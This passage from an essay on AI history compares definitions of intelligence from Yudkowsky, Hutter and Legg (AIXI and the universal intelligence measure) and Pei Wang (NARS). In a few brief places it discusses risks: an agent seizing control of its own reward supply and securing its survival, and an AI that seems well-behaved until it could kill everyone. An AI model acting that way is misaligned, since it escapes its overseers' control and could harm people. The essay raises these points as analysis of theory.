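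Yudkowsky also argued from evolution. If five genes were each necessary for a working eye, and each were present in only 20% of people, one person in 3,125 would have a complete eye. Natural selection therefore tends to make complicated machinery universal within a species. Yudkowsky concluded that AI researchers should study what separates a human being from an amoeba, not the small differences that make one person cleverer than another. The psychologists' g factor measures those small differences instead.

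Yudkowsky scorned attempts to find one simple process behind intelligence, calling them "physics envy". He thought neural networks and evolutionary programs were popular partly because they work on their own and a programmer can use them immediately. He granted that people could train them on any problem solvable with the available computing power. He thought they might help to get a larger system started but could not replace one.

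Yudkowsky expected an AI to develop in a different order from our ancestors, who had very complex brains before they had general intelligence. An AI could begin as a complete but "imbecilic" mind with a primitive version of every necessary part. It could then use what intelligence it had to improve those parts.

Yudkowsky's definition doesn't require any of these five levels. One large network would meet it if the network allowed many problems to be solved with fewer resources. He connected the definition to the levels by claiming that many processes usually have to fit together before they contribute much to general intelligence.

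If that claim is true, it also makes the design very hard to build. *AI-GAs* (2019), which proposes using algorithms to generate AI instead of assembling it from parts, gives three reasons why assembly is difficult. There are many ways to combine the parts, a part that works well with some others may fail with the rest, and engineers would struggle to debug dozens or hundreds of interacting modules. The builder therefore has many parts to adjust and sees no sign of progress until nearly all of them are right. Yudkowsky thought that human designers could use foresight to change several parts at once, which evolution can't do. But nobody seems to have built a working general system from his plan.

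### Efficient cross-domain optimisation

The idea took a shorter form on 28 October 2008, when Yudkowsky published a post called "Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization". Optimisation here means steering events towards outcomes one prefers, and "cross-domain" means doing so in many different kinds of situation. *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* summarises the post's main point, which is that to get from optimisation power to intelligence one has to divide by the resources needed, or by the amount of earlier optimisation that went into the system:

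intelligence = optimisation power ÷ resources used

Yudkowsky measured optimisation power in bits, by how small a target the system hits. If a lock has 1,024 combinations and only one opens it, finding that one takes 10 bits of optimisation, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. His formula for intelligence divides optimisation power by the resources used, so if two programs both open the lock and one uses half as much computing time, that one is twice as intelligent.

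The Singularity Institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adopted the phrase as its working definition in June 2013. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* starts from Legg and Hutter's summary of intelligence as an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and adds the penalty for using resources. MIRI liked the emphasis on performance that outsiders can measure, since people mostly care whether an AI can replace workers or improve itself, not whether it has a particular internal feature. The definition also lets people compare very different things, from thermostats to Einstein.

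MIRI admitted that the definition was imprecise and defended the imprecision by pointing to self-driving cars. Engineers had made great progress on them without agreeing whether a car that follows a buried cable counts as one. MIRI suggested that a more exact version would specify a standard set of preferences and environments, and referred readers to Goertzel's "efficient" measure of 2010. The two sides had nearly the same formula eleven years after the argument on SL4.

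Literally dividing optimisation by resources gives strange results, though. For example, a thermostat that achieves 1 bit of optimisation with a hundredth of a unit of computing could score 100, while a chess program that achieves 20 bits with 10 units would score 2. Results also rarely grow in proportion to resources, so the same program can seem less intelligent when it runs on a faster computer. Comparing what two systems achieve with the same resources makes more sense.

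### Learning from the Web

The best evidence against Yudkowsky's research programme comes from the methods he called generic. On 13 April 2002 he and Goertzel discussed whether a "baby" AI could learn from the internet. Yudkowsky thought it could not, because the Web offered no way to build complex concepts out of simple ones. He thought its links and directories were too simple to be useful, and the meaning of its pages was too complex to learn. He borrowed the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's comparison to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary.

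Goertzel replied that the internet also held financial and biological databases, and that an AI could start with those and move on to closely related text, such as financial news. In May Yudkowsky answered that finance and biology were entirely separate environments and that learning in a domain needs specialised machinery built in from the start. He wrote of using the same dynamics to learn all environments, "I just don't think it'll work".

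It did work for large language models. Engineers make them by giving a neural network an enormous amount of text, much of it from the Web, and adjusting its connections so that it predicts the next piece of text better. They use the same procedure whether the text is about finance, biology or cooking. The models write software, do advanced mathematics and discuss most subjects that people write about, though nobody designed a separate part for each subject.

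Yudkowsky's concept of manageability helps explain why. A network can reduce its errors a little by learning which letters occur together, then a little more by learning words, grammar and facts. Text had the intermediate steps Yudkowsky thought were missing. Goertzel was right that an AI could learn from the internet, but wrong to think it had to start with the databases.

The success of these models also makes the argument from the brain less persuasive. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* treats the brain as a learning system whose built-in assumptions are tiny compared with what it learns. One of Yudkowsky's own examples fits this view quite well. He cited evidence that the brain area for recognising faces also acquires other kinds of fine visual expertise. He took this as a warning against leaving out specialised parts, but it could equally mean that this area is less specialised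 than it looks.

Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he never said neural networks couldn't work, and that he mainly worried about how dangerous they would be if they did. The 2002 chapter gives them some support, since he says there that what these methods can achieve depends on computing power, which has grown enormously since then. They are also right that he didn't favour traditional symbolic AI. In the same chapter, he calls semantic networks, a standard tool of symbolic AI, "poisonous to AI research". But his worry about danger doesn't justify his prediction that learning every environment in the same way would fail.

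A better defence is to separate the training method from the trained network. Training adds no knowledge of biology to the method, so the method is still generic. The network it produces makes a wide range of problems easier to solve, so the network is general by Yudkowsky's definition. In the same way, evolution is generic and the human brain it produced is general. His distinction still holds, but it gives no reason to think that people have to design the parts of a general intelligence themselves.

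How efficient such a network is depends on whether its training is counted. Someone had to calculate the table of sines before a navigator could save time with it, and training a large model takes vastly more computation than getting one answer from it. In the 2008 post, Yudkowsky allowed for dividing a system's optimisation power by the earlier optimisation that produced it, as well as by the resources it currently uses. That would make language models look much less intelligent, but the same rule would also count hundreds of millions of years of evolution against a human being.

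## Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg: reward across all computable environments

Yudkowsky's definition rates a system lower the more computation it uses. Marcus Hutter instead began by asking what the best possible agent would do with unlimited computation. His answer was AIXI, a mathematical agent that tries to collect as much reward as it can in a world it knows nothing about. In 2006 Hutter and his doctoral student Shane Legg turned the theory into a measure of intelligence, and published a fuller account in 2007. An agent's score is its expected reward across every environment a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting more.

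Hutter described AIXI in April 2002 on the Everything list, whose members discussed the idea that all possible universes exist. Wei Dai (2002), in *Re: decision theory papers*, quoted Hutter's statement of the theory's one assumption, that the environment follows computable rules or computable probabilities. The agent doesn't need to know these rules or probabilities.

### An agent with unlimited computing power

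In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a 2003 report that became a chapter of Goertzel and Pennachin's book, Hutter (2007) pointed out that unlimited computing power wouldn't make AI trivial. A computer with that power could play perfect chess by examining every possible game, but it couldn't learn to drive that way, because nobody can write down rules for how a street works as they can for chess.

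AIXI therefore has to work out the rules while it acts. At each step it does the following:

1. It considers every program that could be the environment, meaning every program that takes in actions and returns observations and rewards.
2. It discards the programs that would have returned something different from what it has received so far.
3. It gives each remaining program a weight of 2^(−length), so that every extra bit halves the weight.
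4. It scores every possible plan, including plans such as "press the button, and if nothing happens, try the lever".
5. It carries out the first action of the best plan, observes the result and starts again.

The score in step 4 is

score(plan) = sum over remaining programs *q* of 2^(−length(*q*)) × total reward the plan earns in *q*

Suppose an agent has two buttons and only two programs remain. In both programs, the left button always gives a reward of 0.5. The right button gives no reward in the first program, which is 3 bits long, and a reward of 1 in the second, which is 5 bits long. (Real programs would be much longer.) The weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so the agent treats the first program as four times as likely as the second, which gives it a probability of 80%.

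If the agent has only one press, it should choose the left button, which gives a reward of 0.5 against an expected 0.2 for the right. If it has ten presses, always choosing left earns 5. Trying the right button once, then staying with whichever button is better, earns 10 if the right button gives a reward and 4.5 if it doesn't. The expected total is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 5.6, so AIXI tries the right button. It experiments whenever it has enough time to benefit from what it might learn, so Hutter didn't have to add a separate rule for curiosity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Artificial Intelligence* compares AIXI to a scientist who builds a model of the world while living in it.

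No computer can run AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs to consider and no general way to tell which of them run forever. Some uncomputable quantities are still "limit computable", which means that a program can keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, even though nobody can tell when it has settled. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI's choices are not even limit computable. When two actions are almost equally good, the one with the higher estimated value may keep changing. They also found that a version of AIXI that accepts any action within a small margin of the best is limit computable.

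### AIXI-tl

Hutter also designed AIXI-tl, a version that a computer could run in principle. It uses only programs of at most *l* bits and runs each for at most *t* steps per action. Unlike the programs in AIXI, which are candidate worlds, these are candidate agents. Each outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn.

A bad program could give itself a high rating. AIXI-tl therefore first searches for proofs that particular programs never overrate themselves, and it admits only programs with such a proof. On every turn it runs all the admitted programs and takes the action proposed by the one with the highest rating. This use of proofs is presumably why Hutter told the Everything list that logic matters for decisions with limited resources but plays no role in the unrestricted model.

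Hutter proved that AIXI-tl does at least as well as any other agent within the same limits of *t* and *l*, provided a short enough proof exists that the other agent's ratings are sound. AIXI-tl needs about *t* × 2^*l* steps of computation for every action. Hibbard cites an estimate by the physicist Seth Lloyd that the universe has performed at most 10¹²⁰ elementary operations in its history. Since 2⁴⁰⁰ is larger than that, the universe could not yet have tried every 400-bit program (the length of 50 characters of text) even once.

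### Does only efficiency remain?

In a November 2002 exchange with James Rogers on the AGI list, Goertzel drew from this work the optimistic conclusion that building AGI is basically a matter of saving time and memory. His argument applies if intelligence means maximising some quantity that depends on how a system behaves in a changing environment, such as reward or the complexity of the goals the system achieves. For any such quantity, Hutter's theory supplies a program that maximises it given unlimited computing power, and AIXI-tl comes close to the best that any program of limited length can do.

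Goertzel made clear that the argument assumes intelligence depends on behaviour. People who think it requires consciousness or a particular kind of inner process have no reason to accept the argument. He added that the argument leaves open what hardware AGI needs. The physicist Roger Penrose had proposed that true intelligence depends on an unknown, uncomputable theory of quantum gravity. Goertzel wrote that even if an ordinary computer could be intelligent in principle, only exotic hardware might be fast enough in practice, though he very strongly doubted this.

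The argument also assumes that somebody has specified the quantity to maximise, that the environment is computable, and that the agent is separate from its environment. The last assumption caused problems within a few months.

Even if all the assumptions hold, reducing AI to a question of efficiency leaves nearly everything people would normally call designing an AI still to be done, because tuning the code will not remove a factor of 2⁴⁰⁰. Finding a proof of a theorem also reduces to efficiency in this sense, since a computer could write out every possible string of symbols and check whether each one is a proof, but mathematicians still need ideas about which strings to try. A participant in the discussion of *Failures of an Embodied AIXI* thought it fairly obvious that AGI does not reduce to building better and better approximations of AIXI.

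Rogers was more hopeful about the amount of computation required. Hutter keeps excerpts from the exchange on his website, and *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)* includes a reply, apparently from Rogers, that says the exponent can be small enough in practice to make human-level AGI possible on silicon. Rogers had already told the list that he wasn't at liberty to explain some of his reservations about Hutter's work, so other members had no way to check the estimate.

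### A game against a copy

In February 2003 Yudkowsky told the AGI list that he knew of a challenge that a human could meet and AIXI-tl could not. He promised that it would be fair, physically possible and similar to important real situations, and that only reward would count. This seemed to contradict Hutter's theorem, which implied that AIXI-tl should do at least as well as a human mind copied into a computer, if the copy fitted within the limits of *t* and *l*.

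Legg guessed that the challenge involved Gödel statements, which a formal system cannot prove but which are true if the system is consistent. Someone could show AIXI-tl mathematical statements, including some Gödel statements, and reward it for judging correctly which were true. Yudkowsky replied that this would not work, because people have no special access to the truth of Gödel statements and AIXI-tl could learn from its rewards to accept them, just as people learn from experience. He expected AIXI-tl to do far better than humans at this task.

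His own example was the Prisoner's Dilemma, played once against an exact copy of oneself. Suppose two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns more points whatever the opponent does. But a person facing an exact copy can reason that both will make the same choice, so each will get either 3 points or 1, and cooperating is better.

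AIXI-tl can't reach this conclusion by simulating its opponent. Suppose *t* is a million steps and *l* is 20 bits. Each program inside AIXI-tl gets a million steps, but AIXI-tl as a whole needs about a million times as many, so none of its programs can simulate a second AIXI-tl. Unlimited AIXI has a similar problem, because it considers only computable worlds and a world that contains another AIXI is not computable.

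Goertzel did not believe there were problems that humans could solve easily and AIXI could not. Wei Dai instead questioned the human's reasoning, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had called "superrationality". As Dai understood it, game theorists did not generally accept such reasoning. Yudkowsky answered that the reasoning followed from Dai's own rule for choosing actions, which was to weigh each possible state of the world by its probability if one takes the action. If a player cooperates, the chance that an exact copy also cooperates is 100%.

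Yudkowsky was right that Hutter's theorem doesn't cover this case. In the theorem, different agents face the same environment, which responds only to what they do. In Yudkowsky's game, each contestant faces a copy of itself, so replacing the human with AIXI-tl also replaces the opponent.

It is less clear that AIXI-tl would earn less. Over many rounds it could notice that its opponent's move always matches its own, and then cooperate without knowing why they match. But if both copies start by defecting, the record fits "my opponent always defects" just as well, and the copies might never try cooperating. In a single round there is no record to learn from, so the choice depends on which simple hypotheses AIXI-tl favours at the start.

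*How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning* describes a challenge that involves no copies. The player sees a random-looking 512-bit string *h* and presses one of two buttons. Button 1 pays a dollar. The game then reveals a 256-bit string *s* that SHA-512 turns into *h*. SHA-512 is a standard scrambling function that is easy to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse it. A person would soon ignore the strings and press 1 every time.

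AIXI-tl has difficulty because the shortest explanation of everything it has seen is a program that picks *s* first and computes *h* from it. To apply that explanation to a new round, it has to work back from *h* to *s*. Unlimited AIXI can try all 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, but AIXI-tl can't within any realistic time limit. This game supports Yudkowsky's general claim better than his own example does, because it is exactly the same for every player.

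Goertzel expected to learn how to make an AI moral by raising a young one and watching it develop. Yudkowsky thought this could seem to go well until the AI was powerful enough to kill everyone. He also used AIXI to test such intuitions, because it is fully defined mathematically and nobody can answer an objection by promising to add a feature later. If Goertzel couldn't spot the deadly flaw in AIXI, Yudkowsky wanted him to count that as a "practice loss" and accept that he wasn't ready to build a machine more intelligent than people.

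Goertzel replied that he was typing at 90 words a minute between other jobs and had not thought very hard about AIXI. He wrote that what he noticed in spare moments showed little about whether he would notice a flaw in Novamente, which he understood far better. That is a fair point about the test, but it gave Yudkowsky no reason to think Novamente was safe.

Later critics developed the point about an agent that stands outside its world. AIXI might, for example, drop an anvil on its own computer, because its model of the world doesn't include that computer. A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* who had discussed this with Hutter reported his view that it won't matter in practice. An agent with a camera can watch its own hand write, and so can learn about most of its own hardware. A robot would probably learn to protect its arm this way, but it might not learn to protect the computer that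 chooses its actions, because it can't learn from a mistake that destroys that computer.

### From an agent to a measure

In *Space Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) wrote that Legg "turned AIXI inside-out" to obtain a measure of intelligence. AIXI finds the best agent for a set of weighted environments, while Legg's measure scores a given agent on that set.

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) started from experts' informal definitions of intelligence and extracted what they had in common, roughly an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then defined each part of this idea precisely.

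Legg and Hutter treat achieving goals as collecting reward. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward for an agent π in an environment μ, and they scale rewards so that this total never exceeds 1.

Hutter and Legg take the wide range of environments to be all computable environments. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have the same weight. If each counted for one thousandth, an agent that did well in all of them would have an infinite score. The weights have to shrink fast enough to keep the total finite.

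Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight. An environment's Kolmogorov complexity, K(μ), is the length of the shortest program that simulates it, and its weight is 2^(−K(μ)). This is the chance of producing that program by flipping a coin for each bit. On the reference computer, no program can be the beginning of another. The programs 0, 10 and 110 meet this condition, and their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The weights of such programs never add up to more than 1.

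The agent's universal intelligence is then

Υ(π) = sum over all computable environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

AIXI has the highest possible score when it uses the same reference computer, because it chooses its actions to maximise this kind of weighted average.

In an example with only three environments, a specialist is perfect in the first and useless in the others, while a generalist earns a reward of 0.6 in each.

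| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 5 | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 10 | 0.00098 | 0 | 0.6 |

The specialist scores 0.125. The generalist scores 0.6 × (0.125 + 0.03125 + 0.00098), or about 0.094. So the specialist is more intelligent, although it fails in two of the three environments. The generalist would need to earn about 0.8 in each environment to overtake it.

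If a different reference computer is used, the shortest program for A might have 5 bits and the shortest for B might have 3. The specialist's score then falls to 0.031, while the generalist's stays at 0.094 because it does equally well in both environments. Although neither agent has changed, the generalist now counts as about three times as intelligent as the specialist.

### Choosing the reference computer

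Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of computer could affect which of two agents scores higher, and they discussed limiting how complicated the computer may be. They also argued that one can simply pick a computer, since changing it alters every K by at most a fixed number of bits. But K is an exponent in the formula, so a bounded change can still alter the weights greatly. A difference of 2 bits changes a weight by a factor of 4, and a difference of 100 bits by a factor of about 10³⁰.

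Hibbard showed how far someone could exploit this. They could choose any environment, such as a game of chess, and build a computer on which the one-bit program "1" simulates it, which gives chess a weight of 1/2. If every other program must start with eleven zeros, all the other environments together have a weight of less than 0.001. An agent that plays perfect chess and can do nothing else then scores at least 0.5, while an agent that fails at chess but is perfect at everything else scores less than 0.001.

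Giving every environment the same weight doesn't help either. In his "No Free Lunch" result, Hibbard considered finite environments that never return to an earlier state and gave equal weight to all those of the same size. He proved that every agent then scores the average of the possible rewards, because for every environment in which an action gets a high reward, there is another that is identical up to that moment and in which the same action gets a low one. Legg and Hutter's weights avoid this on any reasonable computer, because they favour environments with some regularity.

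Hibbard proposed writing the environments as programs in an ordinary programming language, with a minimum and a maximum program length. The minimum prevents a few very short programs from dominating the score. He also wanted the programs to work with numbers, since people describe the physical world largely in numbers and predict it by noticing that one situation is close to another.

Hibbard also objected to the preference for simple environments itself. A scientist should prefer short explanations because they are better answers, but the programs in this measure are problems for the agent to solve. Longer programs tend to be harder, so arguably they should count for more. In the three-environment example, C has less than 1% of the total weight. Hibbard accepted that weights must eventually shrink towards zero if the list of environments is infinite, which is one reason he preferred a finite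 list.

The problem also affects AIXI, because the reference computer determines its initial beliefs. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if the measure uses a different reference computer from AIXI's own. Any computable way of behaving, however foolish, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum for some choice of reference computer.

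For example, suppose the shortest programs on AIXI's computer describe worlds in which any action except doing nothing leads to zero reward forever. AIXI starts out almost certain that it is in such a world. If doing nothing brings a little reward, it does nothing and never discovers its mistake. A sequence predictor recovers from bad starting assumptions because the data keep arriving whatever it believes, but an agent's beliefs affect what it tries and therefore which data it gets.

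Leike and Hutter also undermined a weaker claim made for AIXI, that it is "Pareto optimal", meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. They proved that every behaviour is Pareto optimal among all computable environments, because for any behaviour, some environment rewards only that behaviour. The property therefore doesn't distinguish AIXI from an agent that does nothing.

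The usual reply is that researchers should choose a natural computer, without built-in instructions that favour a particular environment. This would exclude Hibbard's chess computer, which was obviously rigged, but nobody has found a neutral way to say which computers are natural. Calling one computer simpler than another requires a language for describing both, and researchers would then have to say which languages are natural.

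I think a small, ordinary programming language, chosen before anyone knows which agents will take the test, would probably give sensible rankings in clear cases, but the choice of language would decide close ones. Goertzel's 2010 measure also has this weakness, though he states his weights openly, so other people can dispute them. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the corresponding assumptions are part of the choice of computer, which makes them much harder to see.

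### Rewards and resources

Another difficulty is that an agent might gain control of whatever issues its rewards. Hutter acknowledged that AIXI might do this, but thought it would probably resist, as most people avoid hard drugs because of the long-term harm. The comparison is not very convincing, because drugs damage the user, whereas a machine that had secured both its reward supply and its own survival could keep collecting the maximum. Such a machine would score very well on Legg and Hutter's formula, which counts only reward.

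Critics most often object to the assumption of unlimited resources. Orseau and Ring wrote that neither AIXI nor the measure could be considered a practical theory of AI, because both ignore real-world constraints, most importantly limited computing power. Pei Wang, who includes such limits in his definition of intelligence, objects for a similar reason.

In their collection of definitions, Legg and Hutter replied that adding such limits is either unnecessary or wrong. If every real agent has limited resources, its performance already reflects those limits. If someone found a way to compute without limit, it would be odd to deny the intelligence of a machine that used it to succeed at everything. This is a good defence of a measure that concerns only results, but it doesn't help a designer choose between two programs that would both eventually succeed, one in an hour and the other in longer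 than the age of the universe.

### Programs and tests

Researchers have built working approximations of AIXI by replacing the parts that no computer can carry out. Joel Veness, Hutter and others developed one called MC-AIXI. It learned to play Pac-Man and Kuhn poker, a two-player game with three cards, as Hutter (2012) described in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

MC-AIXI averages over a large family of simple models rather than all programs, giving simpler models more weight. Each model predicts the next bit from a limited number of earlier ones. To avoid examining every plan, the program simulates a random sample of possible futures and spends more time on the promising ones. The same program learned each game from experience, without being told the rules. This is the kind of generality the theory describes, but on a very small scale, because models that use only a few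 earlier bits can't represent anything as complicated as a street.

In 2011 Legg and Veness published a practical version of the intelligence measure. They generated random programs in a tiny programming language, ran each agent in the resulting environments and averaged its rewards. They didn't need to weight the programs separately, because a given 5-bit program comes up four times as often as a given 7-bit program and so already counts four times as much in a plain average. They also had to cut off programs that ran too long, since some would never have stopped. MC-AIXI scored higher than several simpler learning programs.

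The test makes the formula usable, but the result still depends on a reference computer, because Legg and Veness had to choose a programming language. The environments are also mostly short, strange programs, and doing well in them is not much evidence that an agent could run an office or cook a meal.

Later work has concentrated on how the agent models itself. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues defined Self-AIXI, which relies less than AIXI on searching through plans. It learns to predict its own future actions, estimates how much reward they will bring, and looks for an immediate action that would bring more. Chess players do something similar when they judge a move by imagining how they would normally continue after it.

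By 2025 researchers were studying agents that predict their own actions and the world's responses as a single sequence. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what a copy will choose, as the human does in Yudkowsky's game. Some of this work uses "reflective oracles", hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. With one, an agent can include agents like itself among its hypotheses, which AIXI cannot do. These results address the gap Yudkowsky identified in 2003, but mostly for idealised agents with far more computing power than any real machine.

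### The connection with DeepMind

Legg wrote his thesis on universal intelligence, *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008), under Hutter's supervision and presented it in June 2008, two years before he co-founded DeepMind. Hutter later joined the company, and the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Marcus Hutter* introduces him as a senior research scientist there. The Self-AIXI paper lists eight authors, including Hutter and Veness, all affiliated with Google DeepMind, so the company has employed people to develop the theory.

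AIXI may have shaped DeepMind's founding plan or its best-known systems, but this is only a supposition. It is plausible because Legg had spent years on a theory in which one agent learns from reward in many environments, and DeepMind became famous for programs that learned many games from reward. But reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, was an established field before Hutter began work on AIXI, and DeepMind could have taken the approach from there. Catt and colleagues compare AIXI with AlphaZero and MuZero, DeepMind programs that combine learning with planning, but the resemblance doesn't show that DeepMind's engineers derived those programs from AIXI.

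## Pei Wang: adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources

Pei Wang, Goertzel's colleague from Webmind, defines intelligence as an information-processing system's capacity "to adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources" (*On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). The definition dates from 1995 and has hardly changed since. Hutter's ideal agent has unlimited computing power, and Wang thinks such an agent would not need intelligence, because people use intelligence when they lack the time or knowledge to be sure of the right answer.

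A system has sufficient knowledge for a problem if it knows a procedure that solves it perfectly, and sufficient resources if it has enough time and memory to run that procedure. Wang assumes that an intelligent system usually lacks one or the other, because it is finite, works in real time and is open to new tasks. A hotel receptionist is in a similar position. She can only remember so much and do so much at once. Guests can interrupt her at any moment, and one with a flight at nine needs a travel plan in time to catch it, even if the plan is imperfect. Eventually someone requests something no guest has requested before, or tells her that the timetable she relies on is wrong.

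Wang specifies that the system must be finite, although every real machine is, because most theoretical models ignore the need to manage limited time and memory. Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer, had already studied how people make decisions with limited time and knowledge, which he called "bounded rationality". Wang's "insufficient" is stricter than "limited". A system with limited resources can refuse any task that exceeds them, as a pocket calculator does when it displays an error, but Wang's system has to make a reasonable attempt at every task it receives.

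Wang argues that the system lacks enough knowledge and time when it starts work, since it has no procedure it can count on at that point. This holds even if the system then solves the problem, though it may seem to have had enough of both.

Adaptation, the other half of the definition, means that a system learns from experience within its own lifetime, using its past to predict its future. Wang therefore excludes evolution, which Goertzel counted as a wasteful kind of general intelligence. For Wang, an attempt to adapt counts even if it fails. Suppose a driver learns that the roads are quiet on Fridays and starts leaving home later. If a bridge closure then makes the driver late, the change was still adaptive because it was reasonable given past Fridays.

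For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is an ability that never changes, which he calls instinct in animals and computation in machines. He doesn't claim that intelligence always works better, since a fixed procedure is simpler and faster in a stable world, and nothing works in a completely chaotic one. Intelligence helps when the world changes, but slowly enough for experience to be some guide.

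### The thermostat, exhaustive search and Windows

Wang explained what his definition excludes in a post to the AGI list on 15 May 2007, which Tintner (2007) quoted in a reply. Richard Loosemore had challenged the list to produce a definition that was neither circular nor so broad that it covered any program that optimises anything. Wang answered that by his definition a thermostat is not intelligent, and neither is a program that finds the best solution by going through all the possibilities, however good the solution is. Windows XP can do far more than Windows 3.1, but Wang did not think it was more intelligent, and said both had "little intelligence".

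Wang judges intelligence by how a system came to solve a problem, whether "by design or via learning". Suppose two programs find the same route across a city. A programmer gave the first a complete map and an algorithm for finding the shortest path. The second started with neither and learned the route from thousands of trips. Wang would call only the second intelligent, even if the first is faster. If the city closes a bridge, the second program can learn to avoid it, while the first keeps sending drivers there until somebody corrects the map.

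Mike Tintner thought the definition didn't separate AGI from ordinary AI as sharply as Wang hoped. He argued that an ordinary program can also lack knowledge, provided it knows what to do about the gap, such as which source to consult. In his view, AGI is needed when a system is uncertain about how to deal with its uncertainty. Tintner also wanted two definitions, one for each kind of intelligence, and complained that everybody had left out creativity. Wang replied that his papers already distinguished five kinds of goal that go under the name "AI", and that a working definition guides research and doesn't have to cover every use of a word. He could have added that the openness condition already draws much of the distinction Tintner wanted, because nobody can list in advance the sources to consult for unforeseen tasks.

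### Choosing a definition

Wang wrote in the same post that a researcher's definition of intelligence directly determines the goal of their research and the standard by which they judge other people's. Even researchers who think defining intelligence is a waste of time have a definition, he argued, and they reveal it by what they choose to build, so they can only choose whether to think about it first.

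To compare definitions, Wang borrows four requirements from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who set them out in 1950 before defining probability:

- Similarity: the definition should stay close to ordinary usage. Normal human beings must count as intelligent, non-human intelligence must be possible, and a program that sorts a list should not qualify.
- Exactness: it should draw a clear line, so it can't rely on words as vague as "mind" or "thinking".
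- Fruitfulness: it should help a researcher decide what to build, including which human features to leave out.
- Simplicity: it should be easy to use, ideally naming a few features that explain many others.

These requirements conflict, and Wang admits that each researcher weighs them subjectively, so people who want different things from a definition can't use them to settle an argument. Wang calls the exactness and simplicity of Legg and Hutter's definition admirable, but faults it on similarity and fruitfulness. A mathematician who cares most about exactness could agree with that assessment and still choose Legg and Hutter's definition.

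### Five ways to be like a mind

Human beings are the only example of intelligence that everyone accepts, so Wang treats every definition as a statement about how a computer, C, should resemble a human, H. He describes both the computer and the human by a sequence of percepts P (inputs), internal states S, and actions A (outputs). Lowercase *p* and *a* stand for a single percept and a single action. Wang finds five types of definition, and a researcher would build and test something different under each.

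| Type | What has to be similar | What to build | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | P_C ≈ P_H, S_C ≈ S_H, A_C ≈ A_H | A model of the brain | Compare it with a real brain |
| Behaviour | P_C ≈ P_H, A_C ≈ A_H | A program that acts like a person | The Turing test |
| Capability | *p*_C ≈ *p*_H and *a*_C ≈ *a*_H on chosen problems | A program that solves hard problems | Benchmarks, or matches against experts |
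| Function | f_C ≈ f_H, where *a* = f(*p*) | Modules for planning, learning, vision and so on | Check a list of abilities |
| Principle | F_C ≈ F_H, where A = F(P) | A system that follows one general rule | See how closely it follows the rule |

If the human is a doctor, a structural copy reproduces the doctor's neurons. A behavioural copy talks like the doctor, including the hesitations and small talk. A machine with the doctor's capability gives the right diagnosis for the same symptoms, by any method. A functional copy carries out the same kind of reasoning on any symptoms, including ones the doctor never saw. Under the fifth and last type, the machine has to turn a lifetime of experience into behaviour the way the doctor does. A machine whose only experience is of a warehouse can qualify without knowing any medicine.

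Wang puts his own definition in the last group, together with AIXI. He compares defining intelligence by structure to confusing flying with flying like a bird, and objects that defining it by behaviour would exclude an intelligent alien. He notes that Turing offered his test as a sufficient sign of thinking, not a necessary one. Defining intelligence by capability requires deciding which problems need it. People often answer "the ones only humans can solve", so each problem drops off the list as soon as a machine solves it. Definitions by function have split the field into specialities whose results don't fit together, a complaint Goertzel and Pennachin also made. The fifth type instead relies on one principle, and Wang concedes that most people will doubt it can explain so much until somebody builds a convincing system from it.

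Wang concludes that the five approaches are really different fields that share a name for historical reasons. Many researchers instead expect the approaches to converge, or think each describes one part of the same thing, like the blind men with the elephant. Wang prefers a comparison from a poem by Su Shi about Mount Lu, which looks like a range from one direction and a cliff from another. Each is a view of the whole mountain, so the views can't be joined to make the mountain. His conclusion may be too strong, since a project can borrow from several approaches, as he allows, and a machine that learns well will usually end up solving many problems. But he is right that success at one doesn't guarantee success at another. For example, without a body and a past, even a perfect model of a brain would not behave like a person.

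### From the definition to NARS

Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, NARS, follows from his definition more closely than Novamente follows from Goertzel's. The mainstream method is to specify a function and then find an algorithm for it. This fails if nobody can specify the problem, nobody has an algorithm for it, or the algorithm takes too long. Wang's definition is about those situations, so NARS can't have a separate algorithm for each kind of problem. Instead, it combines a fixed set of small steps differently each time.

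Wang makes each step an inference because the same inference rules apply to any subject. The rules, the grammar and the control routines are built in. Nearly everything else, including beliefs, goals and skills, comes from experience and can change.

"Non-axiomatic" means that the system accepts nothing as permanently true. Since new evidence may contradict any belief, a belief can't simply be true or false, and NARS instead records how well its experience supports it. *Belief Revision in Probability Theory* (2013), an early paper of Wang's that went online long after he wrote it, gives the basic calculation. Suppose the system has checked *n* birds and *m* of them could fly. Its belief that birds fly has two numbers attached, a frequency *f* and a confidence *c*:

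*f* = *m*/*n*

*c* = *n*/(*n* + *k*)

Here *k* is a constant that sets how much evidence the system needs to reach a given level of confidence. Confidence rises with more evidence but never reaches 1. With *k* = 1, one observation gives a confidence of 0.5, four give 0.8 and 999 give 0.999.

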